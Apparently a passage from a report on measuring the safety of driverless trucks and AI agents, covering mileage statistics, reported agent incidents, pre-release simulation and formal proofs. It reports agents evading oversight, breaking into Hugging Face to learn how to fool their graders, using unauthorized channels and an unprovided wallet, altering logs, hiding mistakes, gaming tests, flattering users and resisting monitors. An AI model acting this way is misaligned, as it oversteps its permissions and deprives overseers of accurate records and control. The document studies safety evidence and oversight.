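n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²,

where H is the human rate and λ is the fleet's true rate. The 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly declaring the fleet safer at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, small improvements are very hard to confirm. If the cars were 5% safer than people instead of 20%, the distance would rise from 11 billion miles to 215 billion.

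The safety record of human drivers also changes over time. US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so if a fleet needs decades to show that it matches today's drivers, the comparison may be outdated by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove safety before release through test driving alone, and recommended adding simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot programmes.

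However, mileage is only part of how people judge a vehicle's safety. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher points out that developers take many precautions before a vehicle goes on the road. The researcher prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the developers' existing confidence.

Suppose that tests and simulation have left engineers 90% sure that a truck will have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, with a 10% chance that a hidden fault makes fatal crashes 100 times as frequent. A million miles without a fatal crash would lower the chance of a fault to about 4%, and three million would lower it to 0.6%. But if the fault would only double the crash rate, a million miles without a fatal crash would lower its chance only to 9.9%. A few million miles can therefore show whether a truck is far more dangerous than expected, but not whether it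 is twice as dangerous. These results also depend on the engineers' initial 90% confidence, which has to come from evidence other than the driving itself.

### What Waymo's miles have established

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had covered 1.3 million miles in tests. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. Its researchers published a peer-reviewed analysis of the first 56.7 million, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and the company has since applied the same methods to the rest:

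| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | −95% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo gives. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same counties, and exclude freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injuries, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

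After three serious crashes in n miles, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is 7.8/n. For Waymo, that is 2.9 serious crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 21 for human drivers. Even with so few crashes, luck is a poor explanation for the difference, although a badly chosen human benchmark could explain some of it.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, checked the record by another method. They read the crash descriptions that companies had filed with the federal regulator and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, 64 crashes met this test, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. These judgments are subjective, and many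 descriptions were vague or partly blacked out, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against the cars.

They could do this only for Waymo, because the other companies publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types in driverless and human-driven vehicles. That method covers every company that files reports, but it can't measure how often any of them crash, because a fleet that crashed twice as often in every category would have the same mix.

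### Choosing the human benchmark

The choice of human benchmark can greatly affect a safety comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Much of the gap probably arises because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo weighted its figure towards the busy streets its cars use. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes also raises its human figure by nearly half. Still, Waymo's own rate in the city, 0.67, would be 47% below even the lower human figure.

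Average drivers are also an easy standard in one respect, because they include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In some of its simulations, Waymo uses a stricter standard, a driver who is sober and watching the hazard. It can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

Drivers of newer cars are also a tougher benchmark, since many of those cars brake automatically. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study in which the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

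Empty cars are harder to adjust for. Nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes. A truck with an empty cab also has one fewer person to injure, but it can still injure the people in a car it hits.

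A driverless truck should be compared with professional drivers hauling similar loads on the same highways, in the same weather and at the same hours. Waymo's results are a poor substitute because they exclude freeways. Also, nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the insurance institute's study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

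### What mild crashes reveal about fatal ones

Developers can learn about less severe crashes much sooner because they are much more common. The human drivers studied by Teoh and colleagues had about 68 non-fatal injury crashes for each fatal one. A fleet can therefore record as many non-fatal injury crashes as fatal ones in about a sixty-eighth of the distance. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rates of low-severity events.

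Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show whether they reduce deaths, as the company itself says. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles of Waymo driving, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 on average over that distance, and a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo reports deaths only together with serious injuries.

Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. Because the reduction varies by type of crash, developers can't assume that a driving system will reduce deaths by the same share as injuries.

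A system can also have dangerous faults that people don't have. Suppose human truck drivers have 100 injury crashes per 100 million miles, of which 1.6 are fatal. A new system prevents 80% of them, which leaves 20 injury crashes, including 0.32 fatal ones. But it sometimes fails to recognise a trailer lying across the road at night, which causes two more crashes per 100 million miles, both fatal. Overall, injury crashes fall by 78%, but fatal crashes rise by 45%. After 10 million miles, there is an 82% chance that the fault has not caused any crashes.

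Mild crashes are a better guide to fatal ones when both have the same causes. A truck that often follows too closely will have both minor and severe rear-end crashes, so a drop in minor ones suggests a drop in severe ones. But a sensor that fails only at long range, at highway speed, may cause no minor crashes, so a low count of them doesn't rule out that failure.

Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids fatal mistakes that people make, but crashes caused by people don't include the mistakes that only software would make.

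### No crashes, or none that count

In July 2026, Aurora reported "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions" over hundreds of thousands of driverless miles. That count excludes any collisions that Aurora attributes to someone else.

Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the insurance institute's study, the researchers judged that the Waymo car was probably the main contributor in five and possibly in another five. If Waymo had reported only these ten and compared them with all human crashes, its crash rate would have looked 95% lower than the human rate instead of 68% lower. A fair comparison would also leave out the human drivers' crashes that somebody else caused.

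Deciding who caused a crash requires judgment, and the company operating the truck has an interest in the answer. If a self-driving truck brakes hard for a plastic bag and the car behind hits the truck, the police may well blame the car's driver, even though better driving software would not have braked. Waymo's published comparison avoids this problem by including every crash, regardless of fault.

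Even if Aurora's trucks had no collisions, their mileage would be too low for that to prove much. US police reports record about 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles driven. (Kalra and Paddock's figure of 190 per 100 million is lower because it counts each crash once, however many vehicles were in it.) At that rate, an average driver would have a 23% chance of covering 440,000 miles without a police-reported crash. If that driver caused half of their crashes, the chance of causing none would be 48%. A truck driver who stays mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, would have even better odds.

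### When the software, truck or route changes

The rule of three assumes that every mile tests the same system under the same conditions. Driverless fleets often violate this assumption because their software and hardware change. According to FreightWaves, Aurora planned in autumn 2025 to release new software the following January and introduce two new generations of hardware by 2027.

If evidence restarted from zero with each release, no fleet could prove much. Two hundred trucks that each drive 4,000 miles a week cover about 3.5 million miles a month. With a monthly release, such a fleet could never show that its fatal crash rate was below about 87 per 100 million miles.

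Old miles usually keep some of their value. Suppose that each release leaves every earlier mile worth a share w of what it was worth before. With m miles between releases, the total evidence can never exceed

m / (1 − w).

The fleet of 200 trucks can never have more than 7 million miles' worth of evidence if w is 0.5, or 35 million if w is 0.9. For the fleet to reach 190 million, each release would have to preserve more than 98% of the value of the old miles. Safety evidence loses value much as knowledge does in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model of the data economy, but here the company causes most of the loss by improving its product.

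The value of w depends on what changed. A new map label leaves nearly all the old evidence valid. A retrained model that controls braking may behave differently in any situation, so it has to pass regression tests before engineers can rely on the earlier miles. A new truck model with the same software still needs new evidence about its brakes, steering and sensor positions. On a new route, skills such as keeping in lane should carry over, but the old miles may include no mountain passes or dust storms.

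Waymo's published results combine all its software versions, because splitting the miles would leave too few for each. Recent versions have a large influence on the results. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so roughly a third of its total came in the following six months. But a release that made the cars somewhat less safe for a few weeks would hardly change the average. Waymo relies on its safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and later uses the crash record to check that decision.

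That record gives some reason to think that safety evidence can remain valid after the technology or the driving area changes. Earlier studies found crash rates 64% and 55% below those of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found a rate 68% lower, which they take as a sign that Waymo has stayed safe while changing its technology and entering new areas. Waymo also had fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark in all five of its main cities, from 65% fewer in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues warn that the results may not hold in future locations.

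Waymo's results also may not hold for other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that the driverless cars of Cruise, a competitor that has since closed, crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's. Since crash rates differed even between similar services in the same city, Waymo's good record is weak evidence about Aurora's trucks.

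### Improving is faster than proving

By the rule of three, a system that fails a tenth as often needs ten times as many miles to prove it:

| Fatal crashes per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 200 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (ten times the assumed human rate) | 19 million | 5 months |
| 1.6 (the assumed human rate) | 190 million | 4.5 years |
| 0.16 (a tenth of the assumed human rate) | 1.9 billion | 45 years |

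Engineers might cut a truck's failure rate tenfold with one better sensor or one training run. The improvement does not make their fleet drive ten times as far, which is roughly what proving the lower rate would require. It may also make the miles already driven weaker evidence of the truck's safety.

It is easier to prove that a truck is safer than a human driver when the difference is large. A truck with a tenth of the human rate of fatal crashes has a 74% chance of driving 190 million miles without one, compared with 5% for a truck that only equals human drivers. Waymo could establish its advantage in injury crashes fairly early because the advantage was so large. Measuring a very low crash rate precisely takes far longer.

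Commercial success helps a company run a bigger fleet, which can cover the required miles sooner. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could cover 190 million in about a year. With 2,000 trucks, Aurora could cover 1.9 billion miles in four and a half years. But these miles are on public roads, so other road users bear the risk before the company has shown that its vehicles are safe.

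The faster a fleet grows, the larger that risk could be. After n miles without a fatal crash, the upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes is 3/n per mile. If the fleet then drives another n miles, the limit on the expected number of fatal crashes over those miles is 3, whatever n is. If it drives only a tenth as far before its developer reviews the evidence again, the limit is 0.3.

Aurora plans to grow much faster than that. In a year, 200 trucks would drive about 95 times the 440,000 miles its driverless trucks had covered by June 2026. Based on the mileage record alone, the upper limit for that year is about 280 fatal crashes, while human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one over the same distance. The upper limit isn't a realistic forecast, but the evidence for a much lower number has to come from simulation, track tests, supervised driving and the engineering of the truck,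 because the trucks have driven too few driverless miles to provide it.

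## Safety evidence for AI agents that write and run software

Developers of coding agents can record millions of actions a day, but there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate from those records. Aurora knows what to count to measure the safety of its trucks, although they have driven too few miles to prove much.

### Why agents have no equivalent of crashes per mile

Suppose an agent runs 1,000 sessions in a day, with 20 requests per session and 50 tool calls per request, and once deletes a folder it should have kept. The company could truthfully report one failure per 1,000 sessions, per 20,000 requests or per million tool calls. These rates can also change when the product changes. If the next version does the same work in one long request per session instead of 20 short ones, its failure rate per request rises twentyfold, although users lose no more folders than before.

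The possible harm varies far more between an AI agent's tool calls than between miles driven. One call may correct a spelling mistake, and the next may erase a company's customer records. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire working databases without their consent, although OpenAI had warned about such risks.

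Some harm appears only long after the agent has finished. Suppose use of an agent doubles every quarter and each serious fault takes a quarter to surface. A company that divides the faults reported this quarter by the tasks done this quarter gets half the true rate, or a sixteenth if faults take a year to surface.

The rule of three assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones, but attackers can make future tasks different. Suppose an agent reads a million web pages and never obeys an instruction hidden in them. Its failure rate on similar pages is then probably below 3 in a million. But if an attacker finds wording that works half the time and puts it on 1,000 pages the agent visits, the agent will obey it about 500 times.

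Companies also give agents more permissions as the agents improve. An agent that can only read files may give a wrong answer, while one that has the password to a live database can destroy the database. The first agent's safety record is weak evidence of how safe the second is, even if both run the same model, because the second has a wider operating domain.

### The update that users liked

Commercial use can also produce plenty of misleading feedback. The best-documented case involves a chatbot, ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company thought this could harm users' mental health.

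OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model uses memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

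Suppose, for example, that the main reward signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of ability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

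The A/B test was not an independent check on the training, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A fault that pleases users raises both the reward in training and the test result.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Deployment revealed the fault quickly, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

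Afterwards, the company added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and send some updates first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback. These changes help more with flattery, which people notice once they look for it, than with hidden security flaws in code.

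### What OpenAI found in its own logs

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing cases in which its agents had acted against their developers' intentions. The reporting framework is voluntary, and the company can leave cases out, as *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) points out. The first six cases all arose in training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala).

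In one of the six, a model in training left itself notes to disregard its normal constraints in future work. This happened 27 times, which an OpenAI researcher called relatively infrequent. Another model left itself notes about hiding mistakes from its human overseers. Others invented data or a source, or exchanged messages through unauthorized channels.

By mid-October the total had reached 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the four newest had all happened in June, but that OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, a model under test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In another, which OpenAI rated critical, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The automated grader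 for that task marked some of the responses correct. A grader like this can encourage behaviour it fails to detect, just as the reward used for Cursor's Composer led it to make invalid tool calls.

In September, outside researchers documented how OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language coding wiki, where they reportedly made more than 15,000 edits from mid-May onwards. OpenAI had known for weeks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, and said it had not disclosed the case because it resembled ones it had already shared. Public counts of such incidents therefore depend partly on which ones a company considers new enough to disclose.

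### The attack on Hugging Face

In the most serious incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack.

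Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

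OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant this was, so they made repairs and let the tests resume. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials on July 19, and the company connected the two events the next day.

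| What happened | Where | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users | Public use | Users' reactions and monitoring after release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol deleted files and databases | Public use | Users lost data |
| Models left themselves notes about ignoring constraints or hiding mistakes | Training | Logs of the models' reasoning |
| An agent spent someone else's cryptocurrency | Testing | OpenAI found it about three months later |
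| Agents attacked Hugging Face | Testing | Hugging Face's disclosure and a security alert at OpenAI |

Deployment exposed the first two faults. The others, which make up most of the published cases, appeared during training or in tests meant to measure something else, such as whether an agent could complete a task. Customers would rarely have seen the July behaviour, because OpenAI runs its public products with safeguards that it left out of these tests. When it later added ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software to the same test, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

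OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, but had not run it on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. If staff who receive one of the most severe alerts cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the activity.

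Safety evidence from logs also depends on agents not altering the logs. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents made the record show a different command from the one they ran. The alterations were small, but a company that counts failures by reading transcripts needs a record that its agents can't edit.

### Testing an agent on yesterday's conversations

Bulk testing before release is far cheaper for software than for trucks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such testing to predict a model's faults. OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, removes everything after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, OpenAI grades real conversations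 in the same way and compares the results.

For faults whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the some of these faults where OpenAI could compare it with an older test, a set of difficult prompts, the new method was right 92% of the time and the older test 54%. The new method's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

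For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. It did better on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed noticeably, and those 11 are the ones a developer most needs to know about. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, a fault in which the model uses its web browser to do sums and behaves as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

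Tests that use real conversations are also harder for a model to detect. When Williams and colleagues had a model classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. This matters because a model, unlike a truck's braking software, might behave better when it detects a test.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change files and websites, and an untested model can damage real ones. OpenAI therefore used a second model to simulate the computer's responses. At first, when a third model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator a copy of the code, records of earlier tool calls and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. The result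 is promising, but it came from OpenAI employees' coding sessions. The predictions for GPT-5.4 used only ChatGPT conversations and left out business accounts, the programming interface that other companies use, and the coding agent Codex.

Outside researchers have less data to work with. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with conversations that volunteers had shared publicly in 2023 and 2024. The predictions were useful for ordinary chat, but their errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults most connected with agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work.

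Even a large simulation will usually miss very rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, and a developer would need 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. If ChatGPT's billion weekly users each had one conversation a week, the same fault would occur about 100 times a week. Developers could oversample risky situations and correct for it afterwards, but they would have to know which situations are risky.

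### Searching the records of real use

Once a model is in use, its developer has enough conversations to find rare faults, if it can pick out the ones that contain them. OpenAI has AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse and work out whether the model was the cause. Such conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the company's rules for its models. Even so, if one conversation in 1,000 contains a violation, the judges have to read about 500 of these conversations for each violation they find. This approach also would not have found GPT-4o's flattery easily, since flattery tends to keep people happy.

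Developers can improve monitors as they learn what to look for. After July, OpenAI used its findings to make its monitors better at catching similar behaviour. But monitors may also get worse when the model changes. OpenAI's tests of its next model, Astra, found that the chain of thought can reveal substantially less about misbehaviour than before, according to Fortune (2026). A monitor that worked well on one model can therefore miss more on the next, so a fall in alerts could mean that the model misbehaves less or that the monitor detects less of its misbehaviour.

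### Proving that a program cannot crash

For some properties of software, developers can prove that a failure is impossible instead of estimating its rate. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest such effort. With Theorem, a company that specialises in these proofs, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that many other programs use. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

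The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs unusual inputs to see whether they crash. These fuzz tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. An input of just ten bytes has 256^10 possible values, about 1.2 × 10^24, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about 38 billion years to test them all. A proof covers every possible input, including the one an attacker would choose, which no amount of ordinary use can do.

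Claude proved that 239 of the programs' entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds in data, always exit normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing an internal check. Anthropic's team applied the proofs to the compiled code that the machine runs, so they account for any errors the compiler introduced. The work also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, even though Google's project had been testing these libraries.

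EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the no-crash guarantee. The guarantee applies only to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. If a real machine differs from the model, the proof may not hold. Other entry points to the same library may also contain faults.

A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. An image library could return the wrong picture, and a login page could admit the wrong person. The shared service through which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages was meant to store and list files, so proving that it could not crash would not have ruled out the messages. Someone would have had to add the requirement that one agent must not be able to read what another has written, and then prove that the service met it.

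Proofs also can't establish what an agent will decide to do. No one has a mathematical definition of "delete only the files the user would want deleted", so no one can prove that an agent obeys that rule. Developers can instead prove that the software around the agent works as intended, for example that a gate blocks every deletion outside one folder. The agent may still delete the wrong file within that folder, but the gate limits the damage, and the proof remains valid when the company replaces the model.

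When the code inside a library changes, somebody has to redo the affected part of the proof. Claude has made this much cheaper than when experts wrote every step. But cost was not the only obstacle. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* warns that suitable tools are sometimes missing and that organisations may not adopt verified code even when it exists.

### Capability and safety evidence at different speeds

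METR measures an agent's capability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the agent can complete about half the time. By this measure, the strongest agents had passed two full workdays when METR tested them in February and March 2026, according to SuanNi in *Can AI Go Rogue?*. In another set of tests, they took hours to finish projects that would take people weeks. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, so agents have probably moved well beyond this since.

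At least 16% of the successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's findings. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues, based on first-hand use, that agents also tend to do sloppier work and oversell it when the result is hard to check.

Safety evidence becomes scarcer as agents become capable of longer tasks, because each task takes longer to check. Suppose a reviewer can check a task in a tenth of the time a person would need to do it. In a 40-hour week, the reviewer can check 400 one-hour tasks and, if all are sound, conclude that fewer than 0.75% of such tasks have serious faults. If each task would take a person two workdays, the reviewer can check only 25, and the limit rises 16-fold to 12%.

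Public incident data can't show how often AI agents misbehave, because the number of known incidents depends heavily on who reports them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents from public sources, most of which probably happened in real use. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's own reports on its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post, so the counts can't be used to compare how often the two companies' agents misbehave. Many entries also contain too little detail to judge how serious the incidents were. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep the information investigators would need, including a record of the agent's reasoning and the tools it used.

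Published safety cases for agents rely more on argument than on counted failures. Anthropic concluded in its reports that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work was low but not negligible as of summer 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Alignment Science Blog*. That conclusion may well be right, but there is no common measure for comparing it with growth in the length of tasks, in hours. A useful measure would give the rate of serious failures on tasks of a stated length, with stated permissions, and would allow time for late faults to surface. Companies would also have to count failures in the same way.

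The July investigation gives a rough idea of the difference in speed. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI studying about six days of agents' activity. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing and had so much to read that they had to leave much of it to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine the earlier events in training or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. METR published its findings on August 26, and by September 7 OpenAI was already releasing Astra.

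## Permits, incident reports and liability

A developer learns something from every extra driverless truck it puts on the road, but each truck may also kill someone who never agreed to take part in the test. Governments can slow a release, attach conditions to it, or make someone pay for the harm. Economists who study this choice disagree mainly about how people find out that a technology is harmful.

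### When to release

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the case for going slowly. In their model, a new technology can spread to every sector of the economy, and its productivity grows faster than the old one's. There is a chance μ that it has very harmful uses. If it does, the harm comes to light at a rate λ per year, and each sector that has adopted the technology then has a chance η of being unable to switch back. When the possible damage is large, society should use the technology in a sector only if a year's gain is greater than

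μ × λ × η × L,

where L is everything society would lose from then on by being stuck with it, with later losses counting for less.

In the worked example, μ starts at 20%, the harm takes 20 years on average to appear, and η is one half. The gain must therefore exceed 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%, of the loss L. If no disaster occurs, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40, so society should start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and move faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because the possible damage grows with productivity. These durations are illustrations, not forecasts, because they depend on guesses about the risk.

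In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax on each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know a lot about every sector to set the right rates. It could instead bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let the others use it, a policy Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox.

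The formula also shows the value of being able to withdraw a product. If η fell from 0.5 to 0.05, a tenth of the gain would justify adoption. A company can park a fleet of driverless trucks in a day, but a freight carrier that has dismissed its drivers can't rehire them as quickly.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that society discovers harm only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 30% chance of also doing damage of 5. The expected result for the first period alone is 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5. But full use in that period reveals whether the technology is harmful. There is a 70% chance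 that it is harmless and can stay in use, bringing a second-period benefit worth, say, 0.9 today. The expected total is −0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.13, so the trial is worth the risk.

If nobody can withdraw the technology after the trial, the total falls to −0.95. A smaller trial can still make sense when the danger is less likely. With a 22% chance of harm, the best result comes from using the technology at about 44% of full scale in the first period, even though a planner who expected to learn nothing would refuse it.

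Which assumption is right depends on the fault. OpenAI learned from public use that GPT-4o flattered people, but it found most of the agent incidents it has published during training and internal tests, without needing customers. Gans calls this second way of learning "lab learning" and expects it to work least well when the harm depends on how people respond to a product. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use in a few sectors might teach something and leave the question to later research.

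Delaying the release of self-driving cars can lead to more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes how Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared early and late release in 500 scenarios. Early release saved more lives in the long run in all of them. In one scenario, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, they save 580,000.

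The delayed cars become nearly perfect only five years later than the ones that learned from customers. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the 20 extra years of safer cars on the road, and not from faster learning. The comparison also assumes that regulators can recognise a car that is 10% safer. By the formula in Kalra and Paddock's earlier report, it would take about 51 billion miles to confirm a 10% lower death rate. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry, and thought the best release date lay somewhere between the two extremes. (Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, though RAND says this had no influence on the report.)

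### Utah's permit for an AI prescriber

A permit controls how quickly a company can move from supervised to unsupervised operation. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a rule for one AI product, but only by agreement with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health started a one-year pilot under such an agreement. Its AI prescribes topical acne treatments to adults, who answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

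The rule of three shows how little a clean record would prove at each stage:

| Stage | What a physician does | Serious error rate still possible after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before it goes out | Up to about 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews every prescription afterwards | Up to about 0.6% |
| Later patients | Reviews a sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

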